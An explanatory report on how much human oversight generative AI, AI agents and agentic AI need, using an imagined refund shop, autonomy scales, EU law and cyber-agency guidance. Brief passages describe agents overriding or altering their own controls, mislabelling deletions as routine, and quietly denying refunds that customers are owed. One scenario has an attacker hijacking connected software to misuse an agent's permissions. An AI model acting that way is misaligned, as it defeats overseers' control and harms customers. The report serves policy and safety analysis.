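# How much human oversight generative AI, AI agents and agentic AI need

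## Three kinds of AI system and the ways people stay involved

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable. They monitor the system, check its output, step in when something goes wrong and overrule it if necessary. Oversight predates today's systems, but it became harder once companies began to deploy software that takes actions itself. A program that only drafts a letter has no effect until someone sends the letter. Other programs now send letters, change customer records or pay out money, and some receive only a broad goal and work out the steps on their own. How much oversight a system needs, and what kind, depends first on what happens between a person's request and its effect in the world.

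By that measure, there are roughly three kinds of AI system. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request and leaves any action to a person. An AI agent carries out a limited task in several steps by using tools, which are other software it can operate. In this report, agentic AI means a system of one or more agents that receives a goal, makes its own plan and divides up the work.

An imaginary online shop first uses a language model to draft replies to complaints. An employee reads, corrects and sends each reply, and pays any refund due through the payment system. Later the shop connects the model to its order records and payment system, so that it works as an agent. The agent looks up each order, checks it against the returns policy and pays refunds of up to $100. It passes larger ones to an employee. Finally, the manager gives several agents the goal of clearing the backlog of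 refund requests and reducing its causes. Nobody specifies which requests come first or what counts as a cause. One agent may work through old claims while another reads complaints, finds that a jacket runs small and rewrites the size chart, and a third writes to the courier about broken parcels.

The same language model could serve in all three arrangements. A generative model cannot search the internet or operate other programs until engineers build something around it, as Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee point out in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025). *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and can write to a database has a great deal. The quality of the model is therefore a poor guide to which kind of system a shop has bought, and a list of the programs and data the system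 can use is a better one.

The boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp, though. Many chatbots already use a tool when they search the web before answering. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, requires more than looking things up before it calls a system an agent. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a system becomes an agent when it uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps.

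### The agent cycle

Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes this loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, using the company's coding agent, Codex. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a single request to act through software, such as running a command. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of calls. Planning happens in the same loop, through a tool that only records and updates the list of steps.

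In a short run, the refund agent's first call might fetch the order, a $64 jacket delivered nine days ago. The second call fetches the returns policy, which allows thirty days. The third refunds the $64, and once the payment system confirms it, the model writes a message telling the customer that the money is on its way.

The model outputs text that names an action, and ordinary software carries it out in the payment system. A shop can put a control between these two steps, such as a rule that blocks payments over $100 or a pause until an employee agrees. These controls may not cover every tool. Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. Anyone judging a deployment should therefore ask which tools a safeguard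 covers.

The cycle also makes the final message a poor record of what the agent did. A coding agent's main output is often the files it changed, and it may finish with only a one-line message that a document now exists. An employee who reads only "your refund is on its way" cannot tell which order the agent looked up or which policy it applied.

Agents can pause this loop for human feedback, according to a guide from the AI company Anthropic that Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*. They may pause when something blocks their progress or at checkpoints, which are points fixed in advance where work stops until a person decides. The guide also mentions stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds. These keep an agent from running indefinitely, but they don't prevent a bad payment in an early round.

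### What an orchestrator adds

A tool call cannot express a goal such as "Clear the backlog and reduce its causes", so an orchestrator has to turn it into tasks first. An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a goal into tasks and hands them to other agents. It also puts the tasks in order and changes the order when one of them fails. In the DRCF's example of a travel system, a supervising agent waits for the hotel booking to succeed before it passes the flights to another agent. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), the orchestration layer also assigns each agent its role, restricts it to a domain and settles conflicts between agents.

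Sapkota and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a smart thermostat with a fully automated home. The thermostat holds a room at the temperature someone chose. In the automated home, one agent follows the weather forecast while others handle energy prices and the household's calendar. Together they may cool the house early, on solar power, because a heatwave is coming and electricity will soon be expensive. The agents do this to meet a goal about comfort and cost, without anyone requesting it, so a person could object to the early cooling only if they knew it was planned.

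The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two common designs that have no supervisor agent. Agents can work in a line, each taking the previous one's output as its input, or as a swarm, working at the same time and passing tasks to one another as needed. A system with a supervisor agent can be easier for a person to oversee because the plan probably exists in one place where they can read it, while in a swarm the full plan may never exist in one place.

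### Unsettled words

Definitions of these terms vary. Romain Darous of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, counted around ten proposed definitions in the OECD's report *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. Sapkota and colleagues use "agentic AI" only for several specialised agents that coordinate, and "AI agent" for a single system with a narrow task. The DRCF, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the OECD make similar distinctions. The OECD describes the terms as closely related but not interchangeable in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*.

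Other sources blur the distinction between AI agents and agentic AI or don't make it at all, and EU law defines neither term. Darous (2026) reports in *Agentic AI* that the AEPD speaks of "one or more agents", and that the French advisory council CIANum has a single definition for both terms and prefers "agentic AI". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that "agentic AI" sometimes means a configuration of several agents and that the relation between the terms is still evolving.

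Companies also define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which depends on whether the system completes tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A refund script that follows fixed steps and calls a model only to word the email might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

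Osmond and Jego, who surveyed eleven official and policy definitions, think a system shouldn't need several agents to count as agentic, because one model with tools and a goal already poses the characteristic risks. They are right about the risks, so the definition adopted here says "one or more agents". A single agent that receives a broad goal and writes its own plan poses much the same problems for its overseer as five would. But Osmond and Jego would also call the $100 refund agent agentic, while here it counts only as an AI agent, because the shop has already set the task and its limits. Readers should check the definition in a regulator's guidance on "agentic AI", since the guidance may well apply to a modest refund agent.

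### Where a person can stand

Whatever the label, a person can take part at six points, and the refund shop has a use for each of them.

| Position | When the person acts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Before any work starts | The manager writes the goal, the $100 limit and a list of things the agents must leave alone |
| Approving a plan | After the system proposes its steps, before it takes them | The manager strikes "shorten the returns period" from the orchestrator's plan |
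| Approving an action | Between a tool call and its execution | An employee allows or refuses a refund of $180 |
| Watching | While the system runs | An employee follows payments on a screen and can halt them |
| Reviewing the result | When the work is complete, before anyone relies on it | An employee reads a drafted reply before sending it |
| Auditing later | After the effect | An accountant checks fifty of last month's refunds |

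People sometimes forget the first row because it looks like ordinary management. The AEPD insists that however autonomous an agent is, its behaviour depends on goals and rules set beforehand by people, including its developers, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user. An audit happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop a wrong refund, but it can show that the agent misreads a clause in the returns policy, which lets people prevent the next hundred wrong refunds. Approving individual actions gives the tightest control but takes the most attention, and it can lead to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention after answering many requests.

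Most arrangements combine several positions. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from closest to loosest. In the first, the person directs and approves every step. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, the agent needs approval only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, as in the shop's second arrangement. In the fourth, the agent needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. Other authors have built numbered scales of autonomy from similar distinctions.

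### In, on and out of the loop

A person is said to be in the loop when the system waits for their decision before it proceeds, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while they watch and can step in. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time, so they control the system only through limits set beforehand and audits done afterwards. These terms fit single steps better than whole systems. For example, the same refund agent may wait for an employee to decide on a $180 claim, pay small claims while someone watches during the day, and pay them with nobody watching at night.

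*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm from an automated system. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was a person who had to authorise a grave act. In machine learning, it was someone whose labels and corrections help to train the model. The operator has to stay alert for hours, the person who authorises needs the power to refuse, and a labeller's occasional mistake does little damage. When a vendor promises a human in the loop, it helps to ask which of these roles the vendor means.

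In some systems called "human-in-the-loop", the person makes the decisions and the AI only helps. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, take up a proposal to call these "AI-in-the-loop" instead. The shop's drafting tool is an example. The danger is that employees rely too much on its drafts, and the measure that matters is how well they decide with its help. With the refund agent, the danger is that the system takes wrong actions, which people may or may not catch. Cheng and Cheng expect that as agents gain the ability to act, people will stop taking part continuously and will step in when risk, uncertainty or a policy rule requires it.

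People can also end up out of the loop less deliberately. Automation researchers use an older term, the "out-of-the-loop" problem, for what happens when operators turn from active participants into passive watchers and lose track of what the system is doing. A person whose approval the system needs can still be out of the loop in this sense. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents push their users towards this passivity. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, also pushes them towards it.

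### From a text to a course of conduct

In the shop's first arrangement, the employee supervises a text. It may contain an invented fact, and there may be no single correct reply to compare it with, but all of it is on the screen and nothing happens until the employee has finished reading. With the refund agent, the employee supervises an action, such as a payment that might go to the wrong customer. To judge it, the employee needs the order, the policy and the steps that led to the payment, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents can generate such material faster than anyone can review it. When several agents pursue a goal, the employee needs to supervise their actions as a whole. Suppose the agents try to reduce refunds by moving the refund form to a less prominent page, adding a question to it and reading the policy a little more strictly. Together, these changes amount to refusing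 people money that the shop owes them, and the DRCF warns that customers may find it hard to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund. An employee who approves tool calls one at a time is unlikely to find the problem, because each change might seem acceptable on its own.

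## Working out how much autonomy a system has

Agents differ in how much they do without a person. With the same model and the same access to the payment system, the shop's refund agent could pay small claims alone or wait for an employee before every payment. The difference is its autonomy, meaning how far its designers intend it to run without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user. Others have since used the scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk.

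### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues follow one example through all five levels. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents receives a request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, the tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The user might decide to read reports first and look for data afterwards, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. The agent does only what the user has asked for or agreed to, so the user never has to take control back. Feng and colleagues consider this level suitable for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people who are still learning the skill.

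At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares both the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the tasks, perhaps keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over that task immediately. This suits work that the agent can only partly do, or that people want to do partly themselves.

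At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and stops to ask the user for advice, such as which literature to explore further or whether a source is reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly or take it over. That trade-off seems reasonable for long jobs whose result depends on knowledge or preferences that only the user has.

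At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments. It turns to the user only when it needs a password, hits a failure it can't resolve alone, or reaches an action that the user listed in advance as requiring approval. Its questions are also narrower. A level 3 agent might ask what the finished report should look like, while a level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and waits for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many small decisions where an error does little harm. They also warn that approvers may start to approve requests without checking them, and that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential.

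At level 5, an observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot correct the agent's course. The agent makes every decision and keeps trying when something blocks it. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments, whose actions have no outside effect, and for tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

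### Autonomy, agency and capability

Autonomy is easily confused with agency, which is what a system can do with its tools and access. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents. One can only use a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

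Capability, or how well the system performs its tasks, can also vary independently. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. The refund shop can therefore decide separately whether to buy a better model, whether to connect the model to the payment system, and whether to raise the amount the agent may pay without asking.

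Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that a deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, can't set autonomy and agency independently. The less often a person is there to correct errors, the less the agent should be able to do. They give agency five levels of its own:

1. The agent works only on the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
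3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft record.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

On this view, an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal dashboard can run almost unattended because it doesn't change any official records. An agent that files contracts without human approval would be far more valuable but is much harder to justify. Safin and Balta add that how reversible an action is doesn't depend on who authorised it, so a mistaken refund is no easier to recover if an employee approved it.

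Capability also affects how much oversight a task needs. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so a task that needed an approver under a weaker model may run safely without one. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' claim, since a better model can be a reason to choose a higher level of autonomy, but someone still has to choose it.

### Older scales and a newer one

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels, from the person doing the whole task to the computer doing it all. In the condensed version that later authors usually reprint, the computer at level 5 acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. If the employee overseeing a refund is at lunch, the refund waits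 at level 5 but goes out at level 6 once the time for a veto has passed. Feng and colleagues have no separate level for a timed veto.

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. The levels depend on the roles that the design assigns to the driver, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, not on what each does in practice. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control switched on still has the role of driver. Similarly, an employee who approves refunds without reading them is still an approver. An auditor can therefore use a level to learn what oversight the design calls for, but not whether anyone provides it.

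*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) applies the six-level structure to AI. Reavis, who heads an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, offers the scale tentatively and invites comment. It grades systems mainly by what people approve. At level 0 the AI only informs people, at level 1 they approve each action, and at level 2 they approve a whole plan or batch. At level 3 the AI acts alone within set boundaries and refers anything else to a person. At level 4 people only watch for anomalies, and at level 5 the system can set its own goals.

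One of his examples for level 3 is an AI that can approve expenses up to $1,000 and must pass larger ones on, which is very similar to the refund agent. On Feng and colleagues' scale the same agent is at level 4, so a level number in a contract or sales brochure means little unless the document also names the scale.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, instead measure how much of the program's course the model controls. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what details, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. If the shop made its refund agent wait for an employee before every action, the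 agent would fall to level 1 on Reavis's scale and to the low end of Feng and colleagues'. It would stay at Mitchell and colleagues' fourth level, because the model would still be choosing the next step.

The scales differ most in how they define their highest level, full autonomy. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can't steer a fully autonomous system. In Reavis's, the system can set its own goals, and in Mitchell and colleagues', it writes and runs its own code. The unsupervised calculator agent nearly fits the first definition but is far from fitting the other two.

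### From the kind of system to its level

The three kinds of system have usual places on Feng and colleagues' scale, though the table gives only a first guess.

| Kind of system | Usual role of the user | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Operator (level 1) | Software sends or publishes the output before anyone reads it (level 5) |
| AI agent | Collaborator to approver (levels 2 to 4) | An employee must agree to every action (level 1), or an incoming email starts the agent and nobody can redirect it (level 5) |
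| Agentic AI | Consultant to observer (levels 3 to 5) | A manager edits the plan and takes on some of the tasks (level 2) |

The first row matters because generative AI looks like the safest of the three. If the shop programs its email software to send each drafted reply immediately, the model still only writes text and has no tools, but the employee goes from being an operator to an observer at best. Nobody reads the reply before the customer does, so if it promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the shop finds out from the customer.

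Products also move between levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed thirty widely used agents on the scale as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, the AI that helped people design an agent worked at levels 1 and 2, while the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5. The researchers relied on public documents, some demonstrations and comments from a few companies, and didn't test how the agents behaved, so these levels show what companies say their products do.

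A single product, ChatGPT Agent, spanned levels 2 to 4. Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences when one chat window both answers questions and acts on websites. There is some evidence for this concern. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

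A system can also change level from one case to the next. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and sends each one by email to the responsible unit. When the software's confidence is high, it sends the document without human review (level 5). When confidence falls below a threshold, an expert reviews the document first (level 4).

Autonomy is harder to grade when agents work in groups. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another agent. A refund agent that acts only when instructed could therefore count as level 1 even if all its instructions come from an orchestrator and no employee is involved. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, therefore grades how much one agent may do on its own separately from how many agents run and who coordinates them. The second measure matters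 to an overseer because ten agents at level 4 can send ten streams of approval requests to the same person.

### Questions for placing a system

The scales and their complications reduce to a few questions about a particular deployment:

- Which effects can occur without a person's decision?
- Who chooses the steps?
- What makes the system wait, and is it a person or another program that answers?
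- Once it is running, can a person take over, redirect it or only switch it off?
- What can it change, and can it write and run new code?
- When do these answers differ, for example by amount, by time of day or by mode?

If a form requires a single number for autonomy, the safest entry is the highest level the system reaches, though this doesn't capture the risk of each action.

The shop's drafting tool belongs at level 1 because an employee chooses the steps, nothing reaches a customer until the employee sends it, and the tool can't change anything.

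The refund agent belongs at level 4 because it decides which records to look up and waits for a person only on claims above $100. Its agency is at the top of Safin and Balta's scale because a payment is hard to undo. Nobody watches the payments at night, so no one can stop a mistaken small refund then.

The group of agents with the backlog works at several levels of autonomy. While the manager reviews the orchestrator's plan and asks for changes, the system is at level 3, and when it holds a $180 refund for approval, it is at level 4. If one agent rewrites the size chart without asking anyone, that part of the work is at level 5, and the manager may find out only from the log. The form should therefore list level 5, unless the shop adds a rule that changes to the website need approval.

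Whether an agent can be switched off is worth testing before launch. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had no documented stop option even though they acted autonomously, and some business platforms could only stop all agents at once. A shop that used one of the four agents without a documented stop option might lack even the emergency switch that Feng and colleagues assume at level 5.

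### The case against full autonomy

In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They point out that the language models agents rely on produce false statements that look correct, and that an error in one step of a task can spoil the next. An agent with more access can also do more damage, since one that can buy things from someone's bank account could also empty it.

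On the first four of Mitchell and colleagues' levels, developers still control which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting third parties, for instance. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes its developers never foresaw, and might override the controls people placed on it. Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms at this level and no clear benefit. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance.

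They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions with such high stakes, but it is one extreme case. The rest of the evidence is a review of other writing about agents, which doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

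Some researchers hope that fully autonomous systems would teach us about human intelligence or make up for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it.

Feng and colleagues reply instead that developers choose how much autonomy a system has and can fit it to the task, so autonomy doesn't simply grow with capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea to the organisation that uses the agent. The organisation sets an "allowed autonomy level" according to how much accountability it is willing to accept, on a scale from "hands on" to "mind off". The paper predicts that most real applications will stay on the lowest three of the framework's five levels,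 where people at least supervise the work.

These positions are closer than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which is largely what Feng and colleagues call agency. Their objection to such agents therefore doesn't apply to the calculator agent, even though it runs unsupervised. Coding agents such as Codex routinely write and run code, and whether the objection applies to them depends on how firmly a sandbox constrains them.

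The dispute is over whether a developer's limits stay in force once the agent is running. The reply that autonomy is a design choice assumes they do, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt this for agents that can write their own code. Reavis, who also considers his level 5 unfit for companies today, wants software to enforce every limit. He argues that a policy that an agent should change only development systems is meaningless if the agent can reach the live ones. Fitting autonomy to the task is sound advice when the agent cannot alter the software that enforces its limits, but an agent that can alter it may not stay at the chosen level, as Mitchell and colleagues warn.

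### Autonomy certificates

If developers choose a level, other people need a way to check it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The developer would give an independent body a working agent to test privately and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a new version. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

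Certificates could help developers who combine agents from different suppliers. A system made only of level 1 agents would stall because each would wait for instructions. If all the agents were level 5, they might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit the system. But a certificate wouldn't show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that first needs a single click of approval.

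The test proposed for this scheme, an "assisted evaluation", doesn't reliably separate an agent's autonomy from its ability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then consultation and so on until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent could need help because its designers made it ask or because it is bad at the task, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. A better model could therefore raise an agent's level with no change to its design, although the scale is supposed to keep autonomy and ability separate. Success on a set of tasks also can't prove that an agent will never skip an approval elsewhere, so testers would also have to inspect the software that makes it wait for approval and try to get an action past it.

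Certifiers would also need evidence that companies seldom publish. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. On many business platforms, the customer also makes the final decisions about autonomy. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. If HubSpot obtained a certificate for the default settings, it would no longer apply once a customer switched approvals off. The refund shop would need a certificate for its own configuration and would have to renew it each time it connected another tool.

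## What law and official guidance require

European law, which has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight, starts from what people use a system for and how it could affect someone. How autonomous a system is does not by itself determine how much oversight the law requires. Strict rules can apply to a program that only scores job applicants, but may not apply to an agent that orders and pays for office paper by itself. Much of what officials published on agents in 2026 is advice, although it can read like law.

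### Which uses count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a safety assessment by an outside body, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers only particular uses within eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

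Paying refunds for an online shop is not one of the Annex III uses, so the shop's drafting tool, refund agent and group of agents all fall outside the high-risk rules, even though the group plans its own work. If the shop started to offer payment by instalments and had the refund agent decide which customers are creditworthy, the agent would probably become high-risk, even with the same model and degree of autonomy. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

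Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. If it markets an agent as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, it should expect the European Commission to count those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service won't help if the sales material promotes them. A deployer, such as a shop that uses the agent, can also take on the provider's obligations if it puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

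Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft guidelines as saying that a provider cannot call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A narrow exception to the high-risk category covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a minor procedural task or polish work that a person has already finished. The kind of human involvement can help a provider show that the exception applies. If an employee decides who may pay by instalments and a model only corrects the spelling in the letter, the exception probably covers the model.

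The shop would also be unlikely to avoid the rules by having one agent collect a customer's payment history, another calculate a score and a third send the refusal. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. These guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

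### What an overseer must be able to do

The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build an oversight measure into the product, such as a stop function, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second look at every refusal. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Autonomy therefore affects what oversight the Act requires, but only once a system's use has made it high-risk.

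The provider must also enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the instalment agent, they might look like this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. An employee should be able to notice that refusals doubled overnight.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 40 is good or bad.
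- Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all.
- Intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often overseers may accept a wrong answer. Someone who knows about automation bias can still fall for it. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, and a regulator might reply that oversight also has to be effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives this requirement as a key example of one that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check. It also mentions that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

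Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do someone great harm, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

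### The deployer's duties and when they begin

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employee who needs a manager's permission to reverse a refusal arguably lacks the authority. An employee who has ten seconds for each case has too little support, however well trained they are.

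Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system runs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. When a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people in a use listed in Annex III, deployers must tell those people.

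As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the package entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other parts of the Act already apply, including transparency rules that cover some AI-written text.

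### Decisions without a person

EU data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

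The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made it harder for organisations to use the word "solely" as a loophole by paying someone to confirm whatever the computer recommends. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for details of her score. SCHUFA disclosed the score but kept parts of the calculation secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the score and the lender couldn't.

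Article 22 can therefore apply even when there is a person at the end of the process. But the ruling concerned two separate organisations and did not settle how much review is enough within one. The EU's data protection authorities, as the Article 29 Working Party (2018), had already advised on this in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making*. They expect meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, not a token gesture.

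If the refund shop has customers in the EU, its refusals matter more than its payments. A customer who receives $64 for a jacket has little to contest, but one who is refused may have been legally entitled to the money, since EU consumers can return most online purchases within fourteen days. Lawyers could argue about whether refusing one small refund has a legal or similarly significant effect, but the case would be stronger for a large one.

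The shop's situation could also resemble SCHUFA if it bought fraud scores from another company and its employees turned away nearly every customer with a high score. The simplest precaution is to let the agent pay small claims on its own and send every refusal to an employee who sees the order and the policy and is free to disagree.

### Advice written for agents

The AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 do not depend on whether a system is generative or agentic. But six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have issued joint guidance specifically about agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that, before automating a repetitive process,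 organisations ask whether they could simplify or drop it.

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before the agent carries it out. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that classified its own actions might label a deletion routine. The agencies recommend making this decision by rating each action's potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. Requests to delete logs should always wait for a person's approval, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

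Agents restricted to low-risk tasks still need rules for high-impact actions, because a low-risk task can contain a dangerous step. An agent that tidies a customer database may make only minor changes all day and then propose to delete ten thousand records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. They say an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. They also recommend starting with little access and autonomy, and adding more only as evaluations justify it.

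One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the refund shop. An organisation's agent sorts support requests and looks up customer accounts. The organisation connects it to another supplier's scheduling software without properly checking what that software is allowed to do, and an attacker takes over the software. Because the agent still relies on permissions it received at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. An employee who approves refunds above $100 would be little protection, because the attacker could steal customer data or take many smaller amounts. On a strict reading of "non-sensitive", the shop's own agent may already go further than the agencies advise, since it reads customer records and moves money.

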